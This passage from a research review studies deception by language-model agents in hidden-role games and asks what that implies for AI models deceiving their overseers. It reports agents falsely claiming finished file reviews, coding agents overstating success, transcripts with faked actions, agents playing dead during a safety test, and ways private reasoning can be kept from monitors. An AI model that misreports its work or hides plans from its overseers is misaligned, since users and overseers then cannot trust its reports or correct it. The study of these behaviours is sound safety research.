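The village should also have grown a little more suspicious each morning that the trusted Investigator was still alive, because a Demon normally wants to kill the good players whom everyone trusts.

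### The minion who helped execute her Demon

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. At the Saint's urging, the village was about to execute the Demon, whom it had correctly identified. The Scarlet Woman, a minion, would then inherit the Demon's role. The agent playing her wrote in its private reasoning that if this happened, the "town wouldn't have any way to know".

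She publicly joined the attack on the Demon, but proposed that if the game continued after this execution, the village should execute the Saint the next day. The game should end when the Demon dies, so she argued that if it continued, the dead player had been innocent, and the person who had pushed for the execution was probably evil and only pretending to be the Saint.

The Saint, confident it was right about the Demon, replied, "Fair deal". The Demon then supported the trap with its last words, telling the village that if the game continued, the Saint was the liar. If the village kept to the agreement, it would execute the Saint and lose immediately.

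This is better evidence of planning than the execution of the Baron. The minion predicted what the village would observe the next morning and got the villagers to agree beforehand on the wrong interpretation. Her private reasoning shows that she understood why the game would continue. The Demon also adapted its story to hers just before it died, although it could no longer save itself.

Much of what she told the village was true. The accused player was the Demon, and she was right to raise the possibility that the game wouldn't end, but her inference about the Saint was false. Counting false factual statements would miss most of this deception.

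The good team could have seen the danger, because players know which roles might be in play and a Scarlet Woman would also explain why the game continued. The Saint accepted a test whose result the evil team already knew. Astra or Opus 5.5 might have noticed the danger, and a plan that works on Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence of skill than one that works on either of them.

Patel also thinks the games show limits in how current models plan and reason over long periods. In the two villages, Opus 5.5 did not revisit an old conclusion as more evidence arrived, while Opus 4.6 did not check what else could produce the evidence it was waiting for.

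Patel chose these games because the moves impressed him, so they show what evil teams can do but not how often they do it. A minion might propose its own execution in many games and gain nothing in most of them. According to Blanco, the benchmark's website has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, so someone could count the attempts and the failures.

### Older Claude teams

In an earlier experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus played the same game in a different harness, and the experimenter read a few dozen of the matches. Each player had four chances a day to send a message, nominate someone for execution, use a daytime power or pass. At night it updated its notes and wrote five pieces of strategic advice for itself.

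The evil players knew each other but made little use of that knowledge. The experimenter saw no Demon tell its minions which three good roles were safe to claim. Spies knew every role, but none told the Demon which good players had the most dangerous powers. The players' advice to themselves rarely went beyond persuading others to vote with them.

The experimenter then instructed evil players to message each other and share the safe roles. The evil players did this but little else. Spies still recorded everyone's roles in their own notes without passing them on. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model whose evil players regularly contacted each other without being told to, but their messages contained little useful information, and Haiku was the weakest player overall.

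In one of these games, a Scarlet Woman whose Demon was playing badly argued against it in public and wrote privately that she needed to distance herself from it. Opus 5.5's minion also distanced herself from a doomed Demon, but she had worked out what would happen after the execution and used it against the Saint. The older model's reasoning in the published extract was only about avoiding suspicion.

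The older good teams were also easy to mislead, sometimes by their own members. In one game, a player whom the village had proved good invented a rule about the Investigator, and three other good players used it to justify their votes. The player they executed happened to be the Demon, so they won. In another game, the Demon falsely said that an Empath's result was impossible. Nobody believed the claim, but one player answered it with an irrelevant argument about the Spy, which several others repeated.

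The models sometimes treated a message from a dead player as evidence that the player was alive, no matter how firmly the prompt explained that dead players could talk. The experimenter fixed this by calling dead players "ghosts". Such mistakes could easily ruin a long plan that a model was otherwise capable of making.

The newer models' teamwork therefore looks like a real advance, but we can't tell from this comparison how large it is. The experimenter reported impressions from a small number of games, Patel reported highlights from a larger number, and their harnesses differed. The experimenter guessed that the older Claude models had not been trained to work with other agents, and stronger models may have learned to do so. Someone could test this by running Claude 4 Opus in Patel's harness and counting how often the evil players share useful information.

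The rules for discussion could also matter a lot. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that comparisons between games need details of the discussion protocol as well as the models. It cites Huang and Xiao's Mafia experiments, in which groups of 8 to 46 agents were better at finding hidden players when everyone spoke at once than when nobody spoke. Most of this advantage disappeared when the agents took turns.

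### Win rates on each side

Clocktower Radio, a website that runs games between models, publishes separate win rates for good and evil. Its games have eight players, and a program acts as the storyteller, or moderator. In each match, two models play two games with the same roles, swapping teams after the first.

The harness helps the models considerably by offering only the actions that the rules allow at that moment and by requiring each player to consider several possible explanations of the evidence. According to Clocktower Radio, this requirement significantly improved the performance of all models, even those that already reason before answering. Players also have to compress their memories during the day and again at its end, so a liar's summary must include both its cover story and the fact that the story is false.

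The ratings come from a Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to Elo but fits all the results together. These are eight of the 25 entries:

| Model | Rating and 95% margin | Won as good | Won as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1747 ± 105 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1743 ± 101 | 88% | 58% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 (Medium) | 1698 ± 61 | 76% | 63% | 82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1636 ± 77 | 68% | 42% | 31 |
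| GPT-5.2 (Low) | 1614 ± 58 | 70% | 44% | 64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning) | 1568 ± 46 | 69% | 37% | 87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1406 ± 71 | 54% | 23% | 52 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1227 ± 92 | 13% | 37% | 30 |

A single overall rating doesn't show how well a model plays each side. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same rating, but Kimi won about equally often as good and evil, while MiMo was much stronger as good. DeepSeek V3.2 came 24th overall and Grok 4.1 Fast came 11th, but they won equally often when playing evil.

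Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Kimi's 74% win rate as evil comes from 34 games, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so its lead over GPT-5.2 (Medium) as evil is weak evidence that it deceives better. The ratings of the next six models also fall within the margin of error of Kimi's overall rating. The win rates don't adjust for the strength of the opponents.

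Models that did well as good generally did well as evil too. The two win rates correlate at about 0.76 across all 25 entries, close to the 0.71 that Ahn and colleagues found in Minecraft. This suggests that general ability, including understanding the rules, explains much of the ranking. More reasoning may also help, but not consistently. GPT-5.2 did much better as evil on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse on both sides with the higher setting.

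Overall, the good team won 790 of 1,322 games, or 60%. A rough baseline helps to interpret this. If eight players executed a random living player every day and nobody had any powers, the Demon would survive with probability

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 ≈ 55%

The denominators fall by two because one player dies each day and another each night, except the first night, when the Demon doesn't kill. Evil teams won 40% of games, compared with the 55% expected from random executions, so the average village did somewhat better than chance. Kimi K2.6's 74% is well above the baseline, which suggests that its opponents were often actively misled or failed to stop it from using its powers. But real games include powers that help each side, and a village can choose not to execute anyone, so 55% is only a loose guide.

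The site also counts some of the events in Patel's examples. The village executed the Saint in 61 games, about one in 22. A Scarlet Woman took over from the Demon 114 times, about once in 12 games. But the takeover happens automatically, so the count doesn't show how often a minion planned for it. The Demon killed itself at night and passed its role to a minion 40 times, which is better evidence of deliberate sacrifice. Players also made 210 fake Slayer shots, apparently pretending to have a good role's power to shoot the Demon.

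Clocktower Radio's leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't be used to check the top of Patel's ranking. It puts GPT-5.4, on its low reasoning setting, 42 points above Opus 4.6, while Blanco's figures put GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Opus 4.6 in Patel's games. Small samples may explain part of the disagreement, but the harness and reasoning settings probably also matter. Patel's 430-point gap between Astra and Opus 4.6 is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference, at least in Patel's harness.

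### Teams of copies

Both rankings use teams of copies of one model, which could make coordination easier. When Astra's Baron suggested its own execution, it was writing to another copy of Astra, which was likely to understand the plan. A different model might have misunderstood it or refused. On the good team, using copies is a disadvantage because they tend to share blind spots. Eight people who disagree about how to read the evidence might be harder to fool than a village where several players make the same mistake.

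Researchers could test this by mixing models within each team. They would also need games with people, since both rankings cover only games between models. The experimenter who ran the older Claude games had seen human players learn to trust selected teammates by the end of a game, but the models did not. That comparison is informal and involves models that are now well behind the best, and we can't tell from it whether Astra's fake Investigator would have fooled a human village.

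## How long the agents keep a false role

In one of Patel's Clocktower games, a Demon played by GPT-6 Astra posed as the Investigator until its team won. Most of the experiments described so far couldn't have measured how well the model kept up that role, because they score only the next move or the final result.

### What each experiment scored

| Experiment | Span scored | Listeners | Questioning | Notes the agent had | Measure |
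|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO against people (Wongkamjan and colleagues) | The next set of orders | One per private message | Free replies for ten minutes a turn | None, only a few turns of dialogue | Broken commitments |
| Chat models in Diplomacy (Duffy and colleagues) | The next set of orders | One, or all six | Three rounds of messages a turn | Diary, goals, relationship labels | Broken promises |
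| o3's public matches (Every) | More than 40 game years | One to six | Up to five messages a phase | Diary | Selected episodes, no count |
| Mini-Mafia (Costa and Vicente) | One conversation | One undecided villager | Usually one accusation | Little to record in six short messages | Win rate |
| Six-player Werewolf (Foaster) | Each day's vote, and the whole game | Up to four villagers | Three rounds of debate a day | Private thoughts with each message | Wrong eliminations, Elo |
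| Among Us (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso) | Whole game | Up to five crewmates | Three rounds a meeting | Summary in its own words | Deception Elo |
| Among Us (Mirakhor) | One meeting | Surviving crewmates | Discussion, with some false locations flagged | Free notes or a fixed form | Change in suspicion |
| *QUACK* | One meeting | Up to five geese | A fixed number of rounds | Rooms, sightings, past meetings | False claims, ejections |
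| Clocktower (Clocktower Radio) | Whole game | About six good players | Days of public and private talk | Memories compressed each day | Win rate as evil |

The Diplomacy counts end too early to measure how long an agent keeps up a cover story. If Germany keeps every small promise to England for six turns and then takes Norway, the counts include at most one broken promise.

A win covers the whole game, but it counts the same whether the Demon survived five days of accusations or was never suspected. Every's account of o3 describes the longest deception in the table but includes no count of o3's failed attempts.

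### From one day to the next

Foaster has the clearest published figures on whether deception lasts. For each model playing the wolves, it reports how often the village voted out one of its own members instead of a wolf on day one and on day two.

| Wolves played by | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 53% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 32% |
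| GPT-5 Mini | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3 | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14% | 0% |

According to The Decoder, the researchers think the other six models did worse on the second day because the villagers had more information by then. That is plausible, since the villagers could compare what the wolves had said with a second night's results and a full set of votes.

Foaster calls these figures "manipulation success", but a wrong vote doesn't require any manipulation. After the first night, the village has three innocent players out of five, or four out of six if the Witch saved someone. A random elimination would therefore remove an innocent player 60% to 67% of the time. Only GPT-5 did clearly better than that rate on the first day.

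The second-day figures also leave out many games in which the wolves fooled the village on the first day, because those games ended before a second. With only six players, one night kill and one wrong vote leave two wolves and two villagers, and the wolves then win unless the Witch intervenes. Each model probably played about 30 games as the wolves, so some of the second-day percentages may be based on very few votes.

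GPT-5 also never faced a village of GPT-5 players, because each match was between two different models. Its 93% is good evidence that it could mislead weaker models for two days, but little evidence of how it would do in longer games or against stronger villages.

### From one statement to the next

Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, tracked suspicion after every statement in 100 eight-player games of Werewolf. The speaker privately marked whether its statement was deceptive, and each listener gave it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The program then updated that listener's overall suspicion of the speaker:

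new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old suspicion

If a listener's suspicion of a wolf is 0.4 and the wolf's next statement scores 0.9, suspicion rises to 0.75. If the wolf's following statement scores 0.2, suspicion falls to about 0.37, below where it started. The measure therefore mostly reflects the last thing a player said, and would be slow to show a case that builds over several days.

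Average suspicion of the wolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. Mirakhor likewise found that players usually suspect an impostor more after a meeting than before it.

However, the paper's figures are too inconsistent to trust the size of this increase. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of the wolves' turns. The breakdown by role covers 324 statements, and in it the wolves marked 76% of their own statements as deceptive. Villagers marked 71% of theirs, although they had no role to hide. The breakdown also gives the Doctor an average suspicion of 61%, but the trend over time shows the Doctor staying near 45%.

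The wolves won 70% of these games. In Mittal's version with a Jester, who wins by getting voted out, the wolves won at most 20% of games with each of three models, and the Jester won 60% to 70%. The two sets of games may have used different models, but adding a role can sharply lower the wolves' win rate without making them worse liars.

Agarwal and colleagues took their speaking rules from *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), in which players bid for the next turn to speak. A wolf can bid low and say little, so the number of rounds in a game doesn't measure how much questioning the wolf faced.

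*QUACK* checks players' claims against the movement records of 270 games. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 took turns playing as the crew and as a single impostor. A person reviewed 200 of the results and found that 199 were right.

About 22% of the impostors' checkable claims were false. After a meeting in which the impostor told such a lie, the crew ejected it 75% of the time on average. The rate was 58% for crews played by Claude Opus 4.7 and 87% for those played by GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't give the rate for meetings without a checkable lie, so the crews may have ejected the impostor for other reasons.

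Only 1.3% of the false claims were near misses, and the researchers conclude that even the strongest models are crude liars. This conclusion is too strong because they count a near miss only when a player exaggerates how long something lasted, such as by saying "I was there the whole time" after a brief visit. They also count misleading but true statements as honest, and a completely false alibi can still work if nobody else was in the room.

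### A longer series of tasks

The longest test with a score for every turn uses a consulting job rather than a hidden-role game. In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model do 14 linked tasks for a simulated supervisor, with up to three attempts at each, so a full run had between 14 and 42 rounds. Random events, such as investors threatening to withdraw their money, added pressure. Afterwards, another language model read the whole history and marked each deceptive round.

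Across 11 models, the share of deceptive rounds ranged from 21% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for DeepSeek V3-0324. This share measures how often a model deceived the supervisor, but not how long it kept up any one story. A model that invented a different statistic in every report would score higher than one that told a single lie and protected it for ten tasks.

Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which a small departure from the instructions grows into invented evidence. In one case, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give the round number when it cited a document. The model kept failing, then claimed to have "internalized" the requirement but still cited documents incorrectly. This could be deception, but the model may also have been unable to tell that its citations were wrong.

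The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive rounds when it read the whole history than when it judged only the step after each event. At most 12.6% of these extra cases, or less than 1% of all deceptive rounds, were omissions or misstatements that came several turns later. Although Xu and colleagues say the increase shows that much deception appears long after the event that prompted it, their count suggests that delayed cases are rare or hard for the auditor to find.

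*AgentDecept* (2026), a later benchmark for agents that use software tools, argues that a long interaction is not enough by itself to measure deception. An agent can hide a failure with a later action, or correct a misleading claim before the task ends. The benchmark therefore evaluates each claim when the agent makes it and tracks later corrections. It also runs the same tasks without pressure, which helps separate deception from incompetence.

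### The odds of surviving many rounds

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each round of questioning with its false role intact. If the rounds are independent, its chance of surviving five of them is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Five rounds is the length of the whole discussion in *hidden role games as a trusted model eval*, a LessWrong post that tests models on a one-night version of Werewolf. Over 35 rounds, which is within the range of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the same agent would survive about once in 2,500 attempts. To have an even chance, it would need a survival rate per round of

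0.5^(1/35) ≈ 0.98

A small improvement in an agent's chance of keeping up its role each round therefore makes a large difference in a long game. An agent with a 95% chance per round keeps it up for 35 rounds 17% of the time, while one with a 99% chance does so 70% of the time. A modest improvement in a model could look like a sudden new ability to keep up a role.

For comparison, the impostors in *QUACK* survived about 25% of the meetings in which they told a checkable lie. At that rate, they would survive two such meetings about 6% of the time. Their chance of surviving two would be about 17% against crews played by Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 2% against crews played by GPT-5.5.

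Real rounds are not independent, because a lie told in one round can cause trouble in the next. Foaster recorded this in a game where Gemini 2.5 Flash played two wolves, Nina and Mona. After each message, Foaster asked the villagers how willing they were to vote Nina out. When both wolves gave nearly the same defence, two villagers' willingness fell slightly, from 75% to 73% and from 75% to 70%. The similarity became evidence against both wolves once a third villager pointed it out. The two figures rose to 85% and 80%, and the village voted Nina out.

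Agents that survive the early rounds can also build up trust and other advantages that make the later rounds easier. Astra's Demon became much safer after the Undertaker seemed to confirm its story. GPT-5 wolves in Foaster's games usually ran for mayor on a promise of fair procedures, and the mayor could break tied votes for the rest of the game.

These effects can outweigh the starting odds. If an agent's chance of surviving a round falls from 80% in the first round to 70%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the agent survives all five rounds only 7% of the time. If the chance instead rises from 80% to 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%, the agent survives all five 57% of the time.

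Differences between opponents have a similar effect. Suppose a wolf has a 95% chance of surviving each round against half of all villages and a 65% chance against the other half. The average in the first round is still 80%, but the wolf now survives 35 rounds about 8% of the time, compared with 0.04% if its chance were 80% against every village. Almost all of those survivors faced the weaker villages. A wolf that lasts a long time may therefore have had weak opponents, and its later rounds will make it look more skilful than it is.

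### How false roles break down

**Leaked knowledge.** A liar has to remember which facts the other players don't know. In one Foaster game, nobody died on the first night, and a wolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro named the wolves' target to the village: "We now know that was Diana." The GPT-5 villagers noticed this wasn't public and voted the wolf out. Foaster describes such slips as Gemini 2.5 Pro's most typical mistake, though it says weaker villages sometimes believed the information and followed the wolf's lead.

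Players on the villagers' side make the same mistake. Kimi K2, playing the Witch, revealed whom it had saved, then denied being the Witch and argued that a real Witch would never reveal that. The other villagers noticed the contradiction and eliminated it, even though the Witch was on their side. Leaked knowledge shows that a player is hiding something, but the player may not be a threat to the village.

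An observer can't easily tell whether an agent's contradiction comes from lying or forgetting. In *QUACK*, an impostor invented a sighting of a player who was already dead, but an honest crewmate also reported seeing a dead player. The crews' claims about locations and sightings were wrong 15% of the time, even though the harness gave each agent a record of its movements. Contradictions are useful evidence of lying only if impostors produce clearly more of them than honest players do.

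Better notes can remove many of these errors, as Mirakhor's fixed form for recording visited rooms did. But a deceiver has to remember what it has told the others as well as what happened.

A player who avoids specific claims leaves less to contradict, but a careful listener may notice the lack of detail. When two wolves played by GPT-5 Mini accused a villager of "leadership posturing", another villager replied, "I want examples, not vibes." The wolves had no examples, and the village voted one of them out.

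Agarwal and colleagues found that statements speakers marked as omissions drew more suspicion (62%) than outright fabrications (52%). In the paper's text, however, they write the opposite, that listeners flagged fabrications more reliably. Neither claim is strong evidence, given the problems with the paper's labels.

Impostors don't seem to have become more specific when they were in danger. Just before their ejection, 1.2% of their utterances mainly asserted a fact, compared with 1.7% of impostors' utterances overall. Milkowski and Weninger nevertheless say that impostors shifted towards factual claims at that stage.

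The studies seldom count confessions, and both CICERO and Mirakhor's harness had filters that could remove them. A model may become more honest when the stakes rise. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o deceived the supervisor less often under extreme pressure than under high pressure. It tended to respond to the most extreme events by stating that it should be honest and reliable.

### What changed between 2022 and late 2026

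The best examples of sustained deception have become longer and more elaborate. CICERO had no way to plan a false role and keep it up. In 2025, o3 told different players different stories for much of a Diplomacy game. By late 2026, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were making plans that depended on what the other side would learn the next day.

Better models probably account for some of this. In Foaster's harness, where all the models faced the same rules and much the same opponents, GPT-5 did far better on both days than the others. Patel's ranking also compares models within one harness, but it combines their results as good and evil, so it doesn't measure how long they can keep up a role.

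Better harnesses probably also account for some of the difference. o3 had a diary and CICERO did not, so part of the gap between them may come from memory rather than skill at deception. The comparison between older and newer Claude teams in Clocktower has the same problem.

Weak opponents make some results look better than they are. *So Long Sucker*, a LessWrong post from 2026, tests four models on a game in which a player must eventually betray its allies to win. A commenter pointed out that the models were unevenly matched, since one won 90% of the games and two won none. In *QUACK*, where all the opponents were strong, the impostor won only 24% of the games.

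The evidence shows only that the best models of late 2026 can sometimes keep a false role to the end of a game that lasts several days. Nobody has published a reliable success rate. A good way to measure it would be to replace one player at a time, as the LessWrong test of one-night Werewolf does, and keep the other players fixed. Researchers could then record each listener's suspicion after every statement and compare it with their suspicion of an honest player in the same seat.

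## What deceiving players says about deceiving overseers

The main worry about deceptive AI is that a system might mislead its users, its developers or other people responsible for checking what it does. In the games, agents mislead other players while the experimenters can read everything. A model that keeps up a false role to the end of a Clocktower game has shown that it can fool other models. This doesn't establish that it could fool an overseer or would try to, and few studies have tested either directly.

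### Why games could be informative

To hide something from an overseer for long, a model would need skills that these games exercise. It would have to track who believes what, adapt its story to new facts and choose the right moment to stop cooperating. In Clocktower, the minion who helped execute her Demon worked out what the village would see the next morning and supplied a false explanation in advance. A model that couldn't deceive players this way in a game, where it may lie freely and plan in private, would probably struggle to deceive an attentive overseer.

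Some of this deception is strategic, in the sense that it depends on what the deceiver thinks its target believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish this from conditioned responses. An opossum plays dead as a conditioned response, and a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably doing the same. A poker player's bluff is strategic, because the player would bet differently against an opponent who seemed likely to call. The minion's trap also seems strategic, since it depended on what the villagers would infer. A wolf that accuses its accuser in every game may just be repeating a conditioned response.

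Games also show that an AI can learn to deceive in pursuit of a goal without anyone teaching it to. *AI Deception* describes a system that Meta trained to bargain with people. It learned to feign interest in items it didn't need, so that it could later pretend to compromise by giving them up. The survey also describes AI agents that learned to play dead during a safety test meant to eliminate fast-replicating variants. Playing dead comes closer to deceiving an overseer than anything in Werewolf does, though it was probably a conditioned response too.

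The complete record of roles and moves also makes it easier to tell whether a model misled someone or was simply wrong, which can be hard in ordinary work.

### Why they might not be

A model that plays a werewolf well is doing what the experimenter asked. Smith and colleagues compare this kind of role-play to acting, in which the performer says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a secret service agent has reason to lie to the President about a security breach. The model responded as if writing a story, with lines such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight".

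The comparison with acting only partly fits Werewolf. The wolf does deceive the villagers, because its task is to keep them from finding out which player is lying. But everyone has accepted a game in which some players lie. A model's success as the wolf doesn't show that it would lie to someone who hadn't agreed to this, just as being good at Mafia doesn't show that a person is dishonest at work.

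Banning lies within the game doesn't solve this problem. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) puts a model at the decisive moment of a game based on Secret Hitler, in which a hidden dictator tries to take power. The other players demand to know which side the model is on. A law forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. A model could reasonably treat such a law as another game rule to work around.

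The consequences of lying in a game also end with the match, whereas a model that a developer catches lying outside a game might be retrained or withdrawn. We can't infer from a model's play how it would respond to that risk.

Win rates are a particularly poor guide to a model's honesty, because they depend on opponents, rules and how long the model thinks. When Ahn and colleagues raised GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort as an impostor in Minecraft, its win rate fell from 58% to 21% over 24 games. The model kept postponing kills to wait for a moment without witnesses, which gave the crew time to finish their tasks. Its lower win rate is no reason to think the extra reasoning made it more honest.

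Even a direct count of broken promises may be weak evidence about a model's general honesty. The models that Shi and colleagues tested could be honest in one game and not in another, so we should be cautious about using a game to predict how a model will treat its users.

### How overseers differ from players

Agents in these games hide things from other players, but usually nothing rewards them for hiding anything from the experimenters. This is the most important difference between deceiving players and deceiving overseers, but it doesn't always make overseers harder to deceive.

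| Feature | Players in a game | Overseers | Effect of judging the danger from games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | Cannot read it | Can often read it | Overstates it |
| Records | See part of what happened | May have a log of every action | Overstates it |
| Repeat runs | See each match once | Can run the same task many times | Overstates it |
| Internal activations | Cannot see them | May be able to apply probes | Overstates it |
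| Permission | Know that the rules allow lying | Usually expect honesty | Overstates it |
| Suspicion | Often know that someone is lying | May suspect nothing | Understates it |
| Attention | Follow most of the discussion | May check only a small sample | Understates it |

Applying these results to overseers needs the most care where the agents relied on private reasoning. Agents in the games often wrote down their plots before carrying them out, as o3 did in its Diplomacy diary, and an overseer who read such notes would discover the plot immediately. Smith and colleagues point out that current models are much less capable when they can't reason in writing, and that the most sophisticated deception the researchers know of relied on written reasoning. An agent that had to avoid writing down its plans might therefore deceive much less skilfully than it does in Clocktower.

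But overseers may not always be able to read a model's plans. Game agents had no reason to keep their plots out of their notes, so their openness doesn't show what a model would write if it were hiding something from the people reading its notes. Smith and colleagues add that researchers who identify deception only from written reasoning will count deception as honesty whenever the model didn't write about it. A detector tested on such labels might recognise talk about deceiving but miss deception that the model never put into words.

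Probes on internal activations separated impostors from crewmates almost perfectly in Among Us, but they may have learned to recognise the role rather than deception. A probe gives an overseer an advantage that no crewmate has, but we can't infer from the probe's accuracy in a game how large that advantage would be elsewhere.

Overseers can expose even occasional deception by running a model repeatedly, whereas villagers in Werewolf have only one game to identify the wolf. Suppose a model misleads its user in 10% of runs, and a check catches one in five of those cases. Each run has a 2% chance of revealing a deception, so the chance of catching at least one is 64% after 50 runs and 98% after 200. These figures hold only if the model behaves in the repeat runs as it does in real work, which it may not do if it can tell that it is being tested.

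An overseer who starts out less suspicious than a player, however, could be fooled by a story that would get an agent voted out of a game. Suppose a certain remark is ten times as likely to come from a deceiver as from an honest agent. In a Werewolf game with eight players, two of them wolves, hearing it should raise a player's suspicion of the speaker from about 25% to 77%. An overseer who starts by thinking that 1% of agents are deceptive should raise that estimate only to about 9%.

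### An experiment on suspicion

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) tests how suspicion affects deception. Four agents in Minecraft talk for 35 seconds, and then each chooses one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is deadly. An agent alone in a food room gets two points, two agents sharing a food room get one point each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that enters the deadly room loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does.

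The researchers didn't give any agent a deceptive role, but they instructed every agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret. The informed agent could warn the others and still try to get a food room to itself.

Eight models each played 49 games as the informed agent, for a total of 392. They deceived the other agents in 73% of these games, under a broad definition of deception. In 159 games, the informed agent suggested the deadly room to another agent. In another 122, it gave no warning or supported a plan that sent someone there. Casey and colleagues classed only one game as involving a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

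In another condition, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. The share of honest games rose from about 20% to 58%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been deceptive in 90% of its games, disclosed the deadly room in every game under this condition. But the number of games with false statements rose from one to 42, and Grok 4.6 was the informed agent in 28 of them. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information when another player asked.

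Suspicion therefore made most models more honest and a few lie more directly. This supports the view that unsuspecting overseers are easier to mislead. It is weaker evidence about how a model would respond to a direct question from its user, because these agents owed the other players nothing and their instructions described the information as secret.

### What Meta missed about CICERO

CICERO is a useful test of whether full records protect an overseer. Its developers could read every message it sent in the league and presumably had the plan behind each one, but their paper described none of the betrayals that *AI Deception* later reported from the same transcripts.

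CICERO did not hide its betrayals from Meta. It had no information about what its developers would check, and nothing in its design rewarded it for misleading them. Its league messages were also few enough for one person to read, since all 5,277 would take about 15 hours at ten seconds each.

The failure was in how the developers checked CICERO. They mainly measured whether its messages matched its plan at the time, while Park's team asked whether it kept its promises.

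This case is therefore poor evidence that an AI skilled at games can fool its overseers. But it does show that overseers with complete records can miss deception that nobody hid from them. This problem is probably worse for agents that produce far more text than CICERO did.

### Misleading reports in ordinary work

Researchers have found that agents often mislead users in tasks that involve no game. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough for each model to read in full. Each agent had to report how it had scoped its review, and the instructions neither encouraged lying nor pressured the agents.

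A program then checked which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Another language model compared this record with the agent's final message and any report it had saved.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs analysed, the agent missed at least one file completely. It falsely claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted that the review was incomplete in only 19.6%.

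Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. These false claims could harm users, because a user who trusted one would have no reason to look for the defects the agent missed.

The study doesn't show that the agents intended to deceive, because Smyth and colleagues count a report as misleading if it conflicts with the agent's own record, whatever the reason. An agent might have lost track of what it had read, as impostors in Among Us sometimes forgot where they had been. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded reports that looked successful without checking the work. They also chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so agents in general probably overclaim less often than the ones in the study.

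Coding agents make similar false reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims it examines (69.3%) as overstating the success of a task. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the user's request depended on. That could easily have been an honest mistake, though the user would still have believed the work was finished.

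Writing these reports takes almost none of the skills that hidden-role games test. The agent doesn't have to track several people's beliefs or defend its story under questioning. It writes one overconfident sentence, and the user may never check it. Someone who compares the report with the log can often catch the error, whereas a villager in Werewolf usually has no record to check a wolf's claimed role against. A model could therefore play a werewolf badly and still mislead its users regularly.

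Logs are not always reliable either. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked actions. This is much closer to deceiving an overseer than anything in the games, and no one had assigned the agents a deceptive role.

### Do the same models deceive in both settings?

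No published study seems to have compared how models behave in Diplomacy or a hidden-role game with how often they mislead users in ordinary work. The closest comparison comes from *Four Bridges* and the file-review study, which tested seven of the same models.

| Model | Deceived players in *Four Bridges* | Misled the user after an incomplete review | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
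| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 83% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 90% | 34% |

The last two columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews. The third column includes reviews in which the model simply did not mention the gap.

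GPT-5.6 Terra deceived the other players in only 6% of its games, the lowest rate of any model, but misled the user after 90% of its incomplete reviews, one of the highest rates. Claude Opus 5 deceived the other players in every game but misled users least often.

Across the seven models, the correlation between deceiving players and misleading users is about −0.58, or about +0.14 if we count only false claims of a complete review. With so few models, neither is clearly different from zero, and the sign changes with what counts as deception. The models also used different software in the two studies. This comparison doesn't support the idea that a model's behaviour in a game predicts how honestly it reports its work, but it can't rule out a connection.

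Ahn and colleagues made a similar comparison using MASK, a test of honesty introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The test pressures a model to contradict something it believes, and measures whether it lies. It is designed to separate honesty from accuracy, so a model that gives a wrong answer because it is misinformed does not count as dishonest.

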